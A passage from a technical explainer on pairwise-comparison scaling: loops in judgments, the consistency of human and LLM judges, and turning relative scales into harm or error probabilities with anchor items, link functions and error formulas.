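*c* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *a*(*a* − 1)/2 = 20 − (3 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 0 + 3) = 5

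For *n* tasks, the largest possible number of loops is *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if *n* is even and *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd. For the six tasks here, it is 8. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the actual number of loops to this maximum. It is 1 for a judge with no loops, and 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 for this expert, who has five.

A coefficient of zero requires the maximum number of loops, though Comer and colleagues describe it as the mark of completely random judgments. An expert who tossed a coin for every pair would turn a quarter of all triples into loops on average. For six tasks, that is five loops and a coefficient of 0.375, exactly what this expert scored. But two of the expert's 15 answers cause all five loops. If the expert had judged task 2 likelier than task 3, and task 4 likelier than task 6, the answers would fit a perfect order of 4, 2, 1, 6, 5, 3, from likeliest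 to least likely. With so few tasks, the coefficient may not distinguish an expert who made two mistakes from one who guessed every answer.

The chance level also depends on the number of items. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* that for a fixed share *r* of circular triples, the coefficient falls toward 1 − 4*r* as the set grows. Coin tossing therefore gives a coefficient of 0.375 with six items, about 0.14 with 20 and close to zero with hundreds, so coefficients from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

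Analysts use the coefficient to decide whose answers to keep. Comer and colleagues treat it as if it were a correlation and drop any expert whose value isn't significant at the 5% level. Their example expert would fail this rule, but they judged the experts in their own study consistent. Cooke instead tests whether an expert's answers contain fewer loops than guessing would produce. One expert in Cooke's demonstration data gets a p-value of 0.208, so that expert may have been guessing.

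### Where loops come from

Some loops come from occasional errors in judgment. Under Case V, three items spaced 1 unit apart form a circular triad about 10% of the time if the answers are independent. Such loops don't contradict the model, and they disappear when an analyst looks at percentages over many judgments instead of single answers.

A loop in the percentages themselves is more serious. Suppose most judgments favor A over B, most favor B over C, and most favor C over A. This cannot happen under any case of Thurstone's law, because even with unequal spreads and correlations, the item with the higher mean wins more than half of the comparisons between two items. Researchers call the absence of such loops weak stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as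 often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Case V implies the strong version, but unequal spreads can break it without creating a loop. In the example with three outputs, C ties with B, and B beats A 92% of the time, but C beats A only 69% of the time.

Ranking outputs requires only weak stochastic transitivity, but estimating Case V distances requires at least strong stochastic transitivity. An analyst who checked the three outputs only for loops would therefore miss that the judgments don't fit Case V.

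Judges who weigh several attributes can produce real loops. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. When choosing between neighboring gambles, some people ignored the slight difference in chance and took the bigger prize. When choosing between the two ends of the series, they took the likelier win because the difference in chance was too large to ignore. Tversky had used a pretest to pick eight participants who seemed prone to this, so the experiment showed that such loops can happen but didn't measure how common they are. A series of AI failures, each slightly likelier and slightly less severe than the one before, might produce similar loops in people's judgments of harm.

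AI researchers have deliberately built such loops. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses AI answers scored separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and selects three so that each beats one of the others on a different quality.

Groups can also form a loop when none of their members does. Suppose three people rank a privacy leak, bad medical advice and a slur from most to least harmful:

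| | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | privacy leak | medical advice | slur |
| Judge 2 | medical advice | slur | privacy leak |
| Judge 3 | slur | privacy leak | medical advice |

Two of the three put the leak above the advice, two put the advice above the slur, and two put the slur above the leak. These majorities form a loop, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A model that gives each output one score has to contradict at least one of the majorities, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the resulting scores depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. If nobody compared the slur with the leak, the leak would come out worst without any sign of a problem. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that there can still be a clear top output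 when a loop exists, because one output can beat all the others by a majority even while those others form a loop.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied the same reasoning to individuals in 2011. A person may have a consistent order at every moment but change it over time, so the percentages over many occasions could form a loop even though the person never had circular preferences. This explanation can be tested, because any single order agrees with at most two of the three choices in a loop, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. The three researchers reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of them fit a mixture of consistent orders.

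The dispute is about whether people are irrational, and the answer depends on the choice of test. That choice matters less for scaling, because one scale value per item is wrong on either account. The remedy does depend on which account is right. Researchers can ask about likelihood and severity separately if judges switch between attributes, or fit a separate scale to each group if groups of judges rank the items differently.

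Judgments by AI models can also fail to fit a single ordering. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare 50 items on each of four tasks, two factual and two subjective. In nearly all combinations of model and task, they found more violations of strong transitivity than a single noisy ordering would produce, even with the wording and presentation order fixed. They attribute this to mixtures of orderings, up to the equivalent of about five in one model.

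Their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, so unequal spreads could cause some of the violations, but they can't explain the actual loops. In moral dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Meta's older Llama models against both weak transitivity and a mixture of consistent orders. It reports violations in 7 of 11 instances for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture described most of the Llama models better.

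### Splitting judgments into a ranking and a remainder

Counting loops ignores how lopsided each choice was. HodgeRank, a method Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, also uses the margins. It splits the comparisons into a part that a single scale can explain and a part that forms loops.

The three outputs with unequal spreads show how it works. The *x* values from the normal curve serve as margins: B leads A by 1.41, A trails C by 0.49, and C ties with B. On a consistent scale, the margins around any closed path add up to zero, just as someone who walks in a circle ends at the same altitude. Here they add up to 1.41 − 0.49 + 0 = 0.93. HodgeRank spreads this excess evenly over the three pairs, 0.31 each, and subtracts it:

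| Pair | Observed margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| A over C | −0.49 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| C over B | 0 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

The consistent part is the least-squares Case V fit, before conversion to Case V units. The cyclic part makes up 13% of the sum of squared margins, although these judgments contain no loop. With more items, the method finds the scale that best fits all the margins, and the remainder is cyclic. Some of that remainder may come from cycles of more than three items, which can't be detected by checking three items at a time.

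A large remainder means that a single scale summarizes the judgments poorly, and it shows which items are involved. It doesn't identify the cause, since unequal spreads, several attributes and mixtures of judges can all produce the same remainder. Singh and Davidov add a significance test, which in their simulations detects misfit much better than counting triads does. They applied it to professional basketball results and found lasting cyclic patterns among the teams.

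### Loops in judgments of AI outputs

Recent studies of AI outputs have mostly measured loops in judgments made by models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three chatbots. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did the same with three models and long answers to open questions.

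| Judge | Study | Share of cases with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |

Random choices would form loops 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure. GPT-4-Turbo formed the most loops when the three chatbots were about equally good, as one would expect if slips caused the loops. When Xu and colleagues averaged its judgments over all prompts, the loops between chatbots disappeared.

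There is less evidence on people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 graduate-level judges to compare six answers to each of 50 questions. The judges saw every pair in both orders, which makes 30 judgments per question. Feng and colleagues then counted how many of the 30 would have to change to give a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 when the answers came from models of very different ability and 6.5 when they all came from one model.

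Most of those changes don't reflect loops. The two presentations of a pair gave conflicting results for 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, and each conflict required changing at least one judgment. These conflicts account for about 2.2 changes on the easy questions and 5.0 on the hard ones. That leaves almost no changes on the easy questions and about 1.5 on the hard ones for contradictions between pairs. Feng and colleagues also gave the two presentations to different people, so the conflicts include ordinary disagreement. The figures show that a panel's judgments of similar answers are noisy, but they are weak evidence about whether an individual's judgments form loops.

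The same study has results for 13 model judges on safety questions, which are closest to judgments of harm. The models needed 1.5 to 5.7 changes on the easy set and 3.7 to 9.2 on the hard set. Making the models write down their criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced the required changes by 11% across the hard set. This suggests that shifting criteria caused some, but not most, of the inconsistency.

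When judgments conflict between the two presentation orders, the usual approach is to average them. Magnot (2026), in *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons*, argues that part of such a conflict may be a systematic shift in how the judge uses the scale, and the rest random noise. Separating the two leaves the ranking unchanged in Magnot's model, but treating the whole conflict as noise makes the ranking look more uncertain than it is. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, instead compare answers to reworded versions of each prompt and remove inconsistent patterns before ranking. This filtering should help if the inconsistencies are mistakes, but if they come from judges with different values, it hides a disagreement that the final ranking should reflect.

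### What misfit does to an anchored estimate

Misfit matters more once an analyst uses anchor items to turn distances into probabilities. Suppose A is an anchor with a known harm probability of 1 in 100,000, and each Case V unit corresponds to a factor of ten. The direct comparison puts C 0.69 units above A, which gives a probability of about 1 in 21,000. Adding the distances from A to B and from B to C puts C 2.0 units above A, which gives 1 in 1,000. A fit to all three pairs gives about 1 in 7,500. The estimates for C can differ by a factor of 20, even though nobody's judgments form a loop.

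A real cycle in the judgments can hide differences between outputs entirely. If 65% of judges rank A above B, 65% rank B above C and 65% rank C above A, the best-fitting scale gives all three the same value. The model then assigns A's known harm probability to B and C, whatever their true rates are.

The usual confidence intervals won't reveal a poor fit. Cooke's software calculates them by simulating new judgments from the fitted model and fitting the model again, so they include sampling error but assume that the model is right. Varying the anchor is a better check. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of chatbots by their win rate against a single baseline changed with the choice of baseline. When they compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Someone estimating harm probabilities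 could similarly leave out each anchor in turn, recalculate, and see how much the estimates change.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge who always called the longer answer more harmful would never produce a circular triad. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect such a consistent bias. They also found that a model can give repeatable rankings while making inconsistent judgments. When three small open models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, a Llama model produced the fewest circular triads on all four datasets. A Qwen model gave the most stable rankings from one run to the next but produced the most circular triads on three of the four.

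Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cooke notes that if all experts share the same loop, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, the coefficient of agreement is still a perfect 1. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses with an average correlation of 0.967 between raters. This agreement makes the ratings reproducible, but the nine could still share a misconception about which responses lead to harm.

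A judge's inconsistency partly indicates how inaccurate it is. Feng and colleagues point out that correct judgments must be consistent, so a judge has made at least as many errors as the minimum number of judgments that must change to produce a consistent order. Across their 13 models, the less consistent judges also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But those models varied widely in ability. Among three more closely matched models compared by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o formed loops less than a third as often as Gemini-2.5 but matched human preferences only slightly more often (69% against 68%). In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with people, it had picked the longer answer.

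## How do items with known values turn a relative scale into probabilities?

Pairwise judgments do not fix the zero or the unit of a scale. An analyst can fix both by including anchor items, whose probabilities are known, among the items to be judged and seeing where they fall on the scale. Comer and colleagues wrote instructions for this procedure that cover every step from 20 judges' choices to six human error probabilities (HEPs), the chances that an operator gets a task wrong. The numbers in the instructions are illustrative, but Comer and colleagues also applied the same steps to real judgments.

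### From choices to scale values

Each judge compares all 15 pairs of tasks and says which task in each pair an operator is more likely to get wrong. Each cell in the table shows how many of the 20 judges picked the column's task over the row's task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier than task 1 | – | 15 | 13 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| Likelier than task 2 | 5 | – | 9 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
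| Likelier than task 3 | 7 | 11 | – | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| Likelier than task 4 | 9 | 15 | 12 | – | 16 | 18 |
| Likelier than task 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 | – | 12 |
| Likelier than task 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | – |
| **Scale value** | −0.64 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.49 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The scale values in the last row come from Case V. For task 5, the calculation is:

1. Divide each count in the column by 20, which gives 0.85, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.40.
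2. Convert each proportion into the matching point on the normal curve: 1.04, 0.25, 0.39, 0.84 and −0.25.
3. Add these up to get 2.27 and divide by six, the number of tasks. (A comparison of task 5 with itself would count as zero.) The result is 0.38.

The six scale values average zero only because of how the analyst calculated them, so a value of zero doesn't mean that a task never goes wrong. The analyst also left out the factor of √2 in Thurstone's formula, which makes no difference because the next step sets the unit.

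### The calibration equation

Comer and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the error probability rises in a straight line with the scale value:

log HEP = *a* × scale value + *b*

Logarithms here are base 10. The constant *b* is the log probability of an item at zero on the scale, and each one-unit increase multiplies the probability by 10 to the power *a*.

Suppose records show that task 1 goes wrong 0.0004 of the time and task 6 goes wrong 0.01 of the time. Each known value supplies one equation:

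−3.398 = −0.64*a* + *b*

−2 = 0.84*a* + *b*

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1.398 = 1.48*a*, so *a* is 0.94 and *b* is −2.79. An increase of one unit on the scale therefore multiplies the error probability by about nine. Task 5, at 0.38 on the scale, has a log probability of −2.43, so its error probability is 0.0037, or about one error in 270 attempts.

Fixing the line takes at least two anchors with different scale values, because a line through a single point can have any slope. If only task 1 were known, a slope of 0.5 would put task 6 at 0.002 and a slope of 2 would put it at 0.36, though both lines would give task 1 its correct probability of 0.0004. The slope should also be positive. If the judges rank the two anchors in the wrong order, the line slopes downward, and the tasks they thought most likely to go wrong get the lowest probabilities.

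*Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) uses the same algebra to join sets of items that judges compared separately. If two items appear in both sets, their two pairs of scale values determine the constants that convert one scale into the other. Judges could therefore compare AI outputs about medicine in one set and outputs about explosives in another, and two shared outputs would be enough to put them all on one scale. Converting that scale into probabilities would still require anchors.

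### Four anchors

With more than two anchors, a straight line will usually not pass through all of them, so the analyst fits one by regression. Comer and colleagues add known values of 0.003 for task 2 and 0.001 for task 3. They subtract the four anchors' average scale value from each anchor's scale value and do the same for the log probabilities. The slope is then the sum of the products of these differences, divided by the sum of the squared scale differences:

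*a* = 1.09 / 1.14 = 0.96

The line passes through the point given by the average scale value, 0.03, and the average log probability, −2.73, so *b* is −2.76.

The new line puts task 5 at 0.0041, close to the 0.0037 from two anchors. It gives task 2 a probability of 0.0020, although the known value, which Comer and colleagues report in their final list, is 0.003. This mismatch is useful because the scatter of four anchors around a line gives some indication of how far to trust the line, whereas a line through two anchors fits them perfectly however bad they are.

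### What happens when one anchor changes

Suppose the records for task 6 were wrong and its error probability is 0.1 instead of 0.01. With two anchors, *a* becomes 1.62 and *b* becomes −2.36. The table compares all three calculations, with the anchors in bold.

| Task | Scale value | Two anchors | Four anchors | Two anchors, task 6 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.64 | **0.0004** | **0.00042** | **0.0004** |
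| 4 | −0.49 | 0.00055 | 0.00059 | 0.00070 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.0012 | **0.0013** | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0018 | **0.0020** | 0.0054 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.0037 | 0.0041 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.84 | **0.01** | **0.011** | **0.1** |

The estimate for task 5 rises from about 0.004 to about 0.018, although no judge has changed an answer. If the developer could tolerate the harm in task 5 once in 100 uses, a correction to the records of a different harm would have moved it from acceptable to unacceptable.

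A simple formula shows how much each anchor matters. Let *w* be an item's position between the lower and upper anchors, from 0 at the lower one to 1 at the upper one. The item's estimate is then

log HEP = (1 − *w*) × log(lower anchor) + *w* × log(upper anchor)

Task 5 is 1.02 units above task 1, the lower anchor, and the two anchors are 1.48 units apart, so *w* is 0.69. A tenfold increase in the upper anchor's value therefore multiplies task 5's estimate by 10^0.69, or 4.9. Task 4 is much closer to the lower anchor, with a *w* of 0.10, so the same increase multiplies its estimate by only 1.3.

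The lower anchor is often less certain than the upper one because rare events leave few records. A value of 0.0004 might come from four errors in 10,000 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.001. If the true value were 0.001, the estimate for task 4 should be 2.3 times as high and the estimate for task 5 1.3 times as high.

Extra anchors reduce the effect of such mistakes. In the four-anchor regression, changing task 6 from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the estimate for task 5 by 3.2 instead of 4.9. But the mistake is still hard to spot in the regression, because the anchors' typical distance from the line grows only from a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, which wouldn't look suspicious with four points. Comer and colleagues also found in their real data that an extreme anchor could pull the other estimates toward it, and that this happened less with four anchors than with two.

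### Where to put the anchors

For two anchors, Comer and colleagues recommend the tasks with the lowest and highest scale values. For four, they recommend adding two more at about one-third and two-thirds of the range. (Their own example doesn't quite do this. Two-thirds of the way up is 0.35, which is close to task 5, but they used task 2 at 0.06.)

The same six tasks show what goes wrong when the anchors are close together. Suppose we fit the line using only task 3, with a known value of 0.001, and task 2, with a known value of 0.003, which are 0.21 units apart on the relative scale. The line has a slope of 2.27 and puts task 6 at 0.18, which is 18 times its known value, and task 1 at 0.00008, a fifth of its known value. These two anchors caused little error in the four-anchor calculation, but on their own they turn a small misfit over a short distance into a large error at the ends of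 the scale.

Any estimate outside the range of the anchors has this problem. In the formula for two anchors, *w* is above 1 for an item beyond the upper anchor. If the item is as far above the upper anchor as that anchor is above the lower one, *w* is 2, and a tenfold error in the upper anchor becomes a hundredfold error in the estimate. The weight on the lower anchor is then −1, so if the lower anchor were ten times too high, the estimate would be ten times too low.

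But anchors can't be too far apart. Comer and colleagues warn against putting a task that goes wrong half the time in a set where the next most error-prone task goes wrong once in 100 attempts. Judges would probably all agree that the first task is more likely to go wrong, which would make its scale value largely arbitrary. If that task were an anchor, the error would spread to all the other estimates. They suggest separate sets for tasks with error probabilities below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.5, and above 0.5. An anchored scale for harms that range from one in ten to one in 10 million would therefore need anchors at several levels, close enough together that judges sometimes disagree about neighboring items.

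### Adding up the errors

An estimate combines uncertainty about the anchors with uncertainty about the judgments. Comer and colleagues derive a formula that includes both:

variance of log HEP = σ²/*n* + σ²(*d*² + *e*²)/*D* + *a*²*e*²

Here *n* is the number of anchors and σ² is the variance of their log probabilities around the line. The item's scale value has a standard error of *e* and lies a distance *d* from the anchors' average. *D* is the sum of the anchors' squared distances from that average. The first term is the uncertainty about the height of the line. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope and grows with the square of *d*. The last is the judges' sampling error, converted into powers of ten.

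For task 5 with four anchors, σ² is 0.022 and *D* is 1.14. With 20 judges, *e* is about 0.11. The three terms are 0.0055, 0.0027 and 0.012, so judges contribute a little more than half of the total variance. Comer and colleagues set the 95% limits at twice the square root of the variance above and below the estimate. For an estimate of 0.0041, the limits are about 0.002 and 0.008, a factor of two in each direction. For an item with a scale value of 2, well above the highest anchor, the limits would be a factor of four away in each direction. Most of that uncertainty would come from the slope.

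These ranges are probably too narrow. Four anchors leave two degrees of freedom for estimating σ², so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of the usual 2. The formula also assumes that the anchors' scale values are exact and that the straight line is correct.

Two anchors can't provide an estimate of σ², since the line passes through both. An analyst who uses only two has to get each anchor's uncertainty from that anchor's own records. Cooke's software leaves this uncertainty out, because its simulations reuse the same reference values every time. A badly measured anchor therefore produces the same confidence bands as a well-measured one.

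### Choosing the link function

The straight line in the calibration equation is an assumption about the link function. An analyst could instead assume that the probability *p* itself rises evenly with the scale value (a linear link), or that the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), does (a logit link). The table applies the three links to the four unanchored tasks and to three imaginary items outside the range, with the anchors at 0.0004 and 0.01.

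| Item | Scale value | Linear | Logarithmic | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | −1 | −0.0019 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| Task 4 | −0.49 | 0.0014 | 0.00055 | 0.00055 |
| Task 3 | −0.15 | 0.0036 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Task 2 | 0.06 | 0.0049 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Task 5 | 0.38 | 0.0070 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |
| Imaginary | 2 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Imaginary | 3 | 0.024 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

Between the anchors, the linear link gives estimates two to three times as high as the other links do, and just below the lowest anchor it gives a negative probability. The logarithmic link can't give a negative probability, but it gives probabilities above 1 for scale values above 2.96. The logit link always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

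For small probabilities, the logarithmic and logit links are nearly the same, because *p*/(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*. They differ when an anchor is large. For an item halfway between anchors of 0.001 and 0.5 on the relative scale, the logarithmic link gives 0.022 and the logit link gives 0.031. An analyst who studies only rare harms could use either, but the logit link is safer for a set that includes common ones.

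Additional anchors can help an analyst choose between links. In the example, the logarithmic link misses task 3's known value of 0.001 by a factor of 1.2, while the linear link misses it by a factor of 3.6. Task 2 doesn't help, because the logarithmic link underestimates its known value of 0.003 by a factor of about 1.6 and the linear link overestimates it by about the same factor. No anchor in this range could distinguish the logarithmic link from the logit, because that requires an item that goes wrong at least a tenth of the time.

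Comer and colleagues used judgments from 19 instructors of nuclear plant operators, who compared a set of 15 complex tasks and a set of 20 simpler ones. They checked whether the scale values correlated better with other estimates of the tasks' error probabilities or with the logarithms of those estimates.

| Tasks | Other estimates | Correlation with probability | Correlation with its logarithm |
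|---|---|---|---|
| 15 complex | the instructors' direct estimates | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 20 simpler | the instructors' direct estimates | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 20 simpler | a published handbook | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The logarithm did better every time, although the difference was statistically significant only for the simpler tasks. This is good evidence against a linear link, though Comer and colleagues went further and called it conclusive. They didn't test the logit, and they compared the scale with other people's estimates instead of recorded errors. If experts distort small probabilities in the same way whether they compare tasks or estimate directly, the correlation would be high even if the link were wrong.

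Seaver and Stillwell, who had recommended the logarithmic link a year earlier, were more cautious. They considered the conversion to probabilities a particularly weak step and thought the logarithm had little empirical support. They also mentioned a power function, which makes the scale value proportional to the probability raised to some power. This function requires positive scale values with a meaningful zero, so an analyst would have to find that zero first. Three of the six tasks in the example have negative values.

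### When no known value exists

Often no item in the set has a reliable record of how often it occurs. Seaver and Stillwell describe two solutions. The first is to add events of another kind whose frequencies are well documented, such as deaths from various causes. Judges then have to compare, for example, an operator misreading a meter with a fatal accident at home, and they may know little about the second. Seaver and Stillwell prefer the other solution, which is to have the experts estimate the anchors' probabilities directly. Comer and colleagues add that the experts should do this after the comparisons, when the analyst knows which tasks are at the ends of the scale.

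Estimating the anchors directly brings the weaknesses of direct estimation back into the result. If the experts set both anchors ten times too low, every estimate will be ten times too low. The comparisons can still improve the spacing of the items between the anchors, but not the overall level.

### One reference value and an assumption about judges

Cooke's model needs only one known value because it assumes that judges choose in proportion to failure rates, which fixes the unit of the scale in advance. The six-task example shows how much the estimates depend on this assumption. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same 300 judgments makes task 6 about 11 times as likely to go wrong as task 1. With task 1's known value of 0.0004 as the reference, the estimate for task 6 is 0.0043, less than half its known value of 0.01, and the estimate for task 5 is 0.0021, compared with a known value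 of 0.0037. If the analyst uses task 6 as the reference instead, the estimate for task 1 is 0.0009, more than twice its known value.

The two known values differ by a factor of 25, but the judgments imply a factor between roughly 5 and 21 (95% range). Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this mismatch, so judges who produced these counts would probably be noisier than the model assumes. The numbers here are illustrative and don't show how real judges behave. Running the same check on real judgments requires at least two known values, and an analyst with only one has to take the model's assumption about noise on trust.

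### Asking how many times likelier

Judges can also say how many times more likely one item is than another. Seaver and Stillwell describe a procedure where an expert ranks the events roughly, then gives a ratio for each neighboring pair. For *n* events, this takes *n* − 1 ratios and one known probability.

In their example, an expert judges seven ways in which an operator might miss a warning on a display. The first has a known probability of 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19. The expert considers the second three times as likely as the first, so its odds are 3 to 19 and its probability is 0.136. Applying the remaining ratios in the same way gives the other five probabilities of 0.095, 0.24, 0.863, 0.969 and 0.984.

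Seaver and Stillwell multiply odds because multiplying probabilities would soon give values above 1. For example, the expert called the fifth event 20 times as likely as the fourth, which had a probability of 0.24, and 20 times 0.24 is 4.8. Multiplying odds always gives a valid probability, but it may not be the one the expert had in mind, because people who say "20 times as likely" probably mean 20 times the probability. For rare harms, the two readings give almost the same result.

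If the odds assigned to the known item are too low by a factor of three, the estimated odds of every other event will be too low by the same factor. Errors in the ratios, however, build up along the chain. If each of six ratios is typically wrong by a factor of two, independently of the others, the estimated odds of the last event will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reduces this problem by fitting more ratios than the minimum all at once. The method models the logarithm of each stated ratio as the difference between two items' log values plus random error, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the values. One item's value has to be fixed, and comparisons have to link all the others to it.

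Moss applied this to six researchers' judgments of the value of 15 books, papers and other pieces of research, with one paper's value set at 1. The results show how imprecise stated ratios can be. For one researcher, the 95% interval for the value of Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* ran from 135 to about 150,000 times the value of the reference paper. In one version of the model, combining all six researchers' judgments narrowed the interval to between 44 and 10,740 times. These figures are only multiples of the reference paper's value, which nobody had measured in any outside unit.

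Moss and the nuclear analysts disagree about how to handle inconsistent ratios. If an expert says that A is three times as likely as B and B is twice as likely as C, then A should be six times as likely as C. If the expert gave a different ratio for A and C, Seaver and Stillwell would point out the inconsistency and ask the expert to resolve it. Moss advises judges not to strive for consistency, because they would then base later answers on earlier ones. Moss has the better argument when there are many judgments, since independent errors tend to cancel out. When there are only enough ratios to link the items, correcting an obvious slip is probably more important than keeping the judgments independent.

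Ratios may also be too hard for people to judge. Seaver and Stillwell cite a 1978 experiment in which people could generally tell which of two events was more likely if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but were poor at saying how many times more likely it was. A ratio gives the analyst more information than a choice, but the extra information may not be accurate.

### Finding a zero by combining items

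Thurstone looked for a way to find a scale's zero without any outside measurement. His approach, which he and Lyle Jones published in 1957, compares bundles of items as well as single ones. *The Measurement of Value* reports an experiment that located the zero of a utility scale this way and showed that subjective values are additive.

Suppose two gifts, A and B, have scale values of 1.0 and 1.4, and the two together have a scale value of 3.1. The zero of this scale is arbitrary, so each of the three numbers is the true value plus the same unknown constant *c*. If the true values add up, then

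(1.0 − *c*) + (1.4 − *c*) = 3.1 − *c*

and *c* is −0.7. The true zero is at −0.7 on the old scale, which makes A worth 1.7, B worth 2.1 and the pair worth 3.8. It now makes sense to say that B is worth 1.2 times as much as A. The unit is still arbitrary, so the method turns an interval scale into a ratio scale. Jones, Shuford and Bock (1960), in *A rational origin obtained by the method of contingent paired comparisons*, followed with another method for finding an origin.

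The method requires each item's value to be independent of the others. A second copy of the same book adds little to the first, and a lamp without a bulb is worth less than half of what the two are worth together. Harms can interact in the same way. For example, a leaked address is much more dangerous if a stalker has also learned the victim's daily routine.

Comparing bundles of harms can't establish the absolute level of rare probabilities. If harms A and B are rare and independent, the chance that at least one happens is almost exactly the sum of their chances. If every chance is multiplied by 1,000 and remains small, the sums still hold and the comparisons come out the same, so an analyst would still need one known value. The approach is more promising for severity, where zero naturally means no harm.

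In *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004), Böckenholt treats the missing origin as a problem for comparing people as well as items. Someone may prefer one item to another without finding either attractive, so two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes everything on the list and the other dislikes everything. The paper offers three methods that may locate the origin by comparing nested statistical models, in which one model is a restricted version of another. An analyst can then test whether the data support the added assumptions.

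### Adding a threshold question

Another way to fix the zero is to ask judges a yes-or-no question about each item, such as whether a harm is serious enough to act on. The analyst treats the threshold for a "yes" as one more item in the comparisons and sets its scale value to zero. A "yes" counts as a win for the item over the threshold, and a "no" as a loss. Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" in AI training data can be used the same way. The unit still comes from the noise in the judgments, and the zero means whatever the judges took the threshold to be.

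*Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff* (Orme, 2009) tested whether such a threshold means the same thing to different people. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which makes tools for MaxDiff surveys, where people pick the best and worst of several items. A first group of 150 Democratic-leaning Americans judged 30 political goals. Orme then split the goals into the 15 most and 15 least popular, and gave each half to a different group. These groups also rated five of their goals from 1 to 5, and Orme placed the threshold between 3 and 4.

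The threshold should have put the two halves back into their original positions, but only partly did so. The combined scale explained 70% of the variation in the original one, compared with 96% when Orme randomly split the first group in two and compared the two subgroups. The mismatch apparently arose because each group adjusted the rating scale to the goals it saw, which moved the threshold. People who saw only the popular goals gave their favorite an average rating of 3.98, and people who saw only the unpopular ones gave theirs 3.99.

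Comparisons with something outside the set worked better. Orme asked other groups to name the best and worst goals they could think of, then compare these with goals from the survey. Of the people shown the unpopular half, 70% preferred their own best idea to their favorite from the survey, compared with only 25% of those shown the popular half. With these comparisons, the combined scale explained 91% of the variation. This suggests that a shared reference item provides a more consistent zero point than a point on a rating scale. The method assumes that the two groups' best ideas were equally good and their worst equally bad, which is plausible for groups recruited in the same way but less so for judges from different professions or countries.

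A threshold can fix an absolute probability only if it is stated as a probability, as in "Would this happen more often than once in 1,000 times?" Two such questions, with thresholds such as one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, would determine both constants in the calibration equation without any recorded frequencies. But the judges would then need a sense of how rare one in 100,000 is, which pairwise judgments were supposed to make unnecessary.

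## Do anchored comparisons match recorded frequencies, and do they beat direct estimates?

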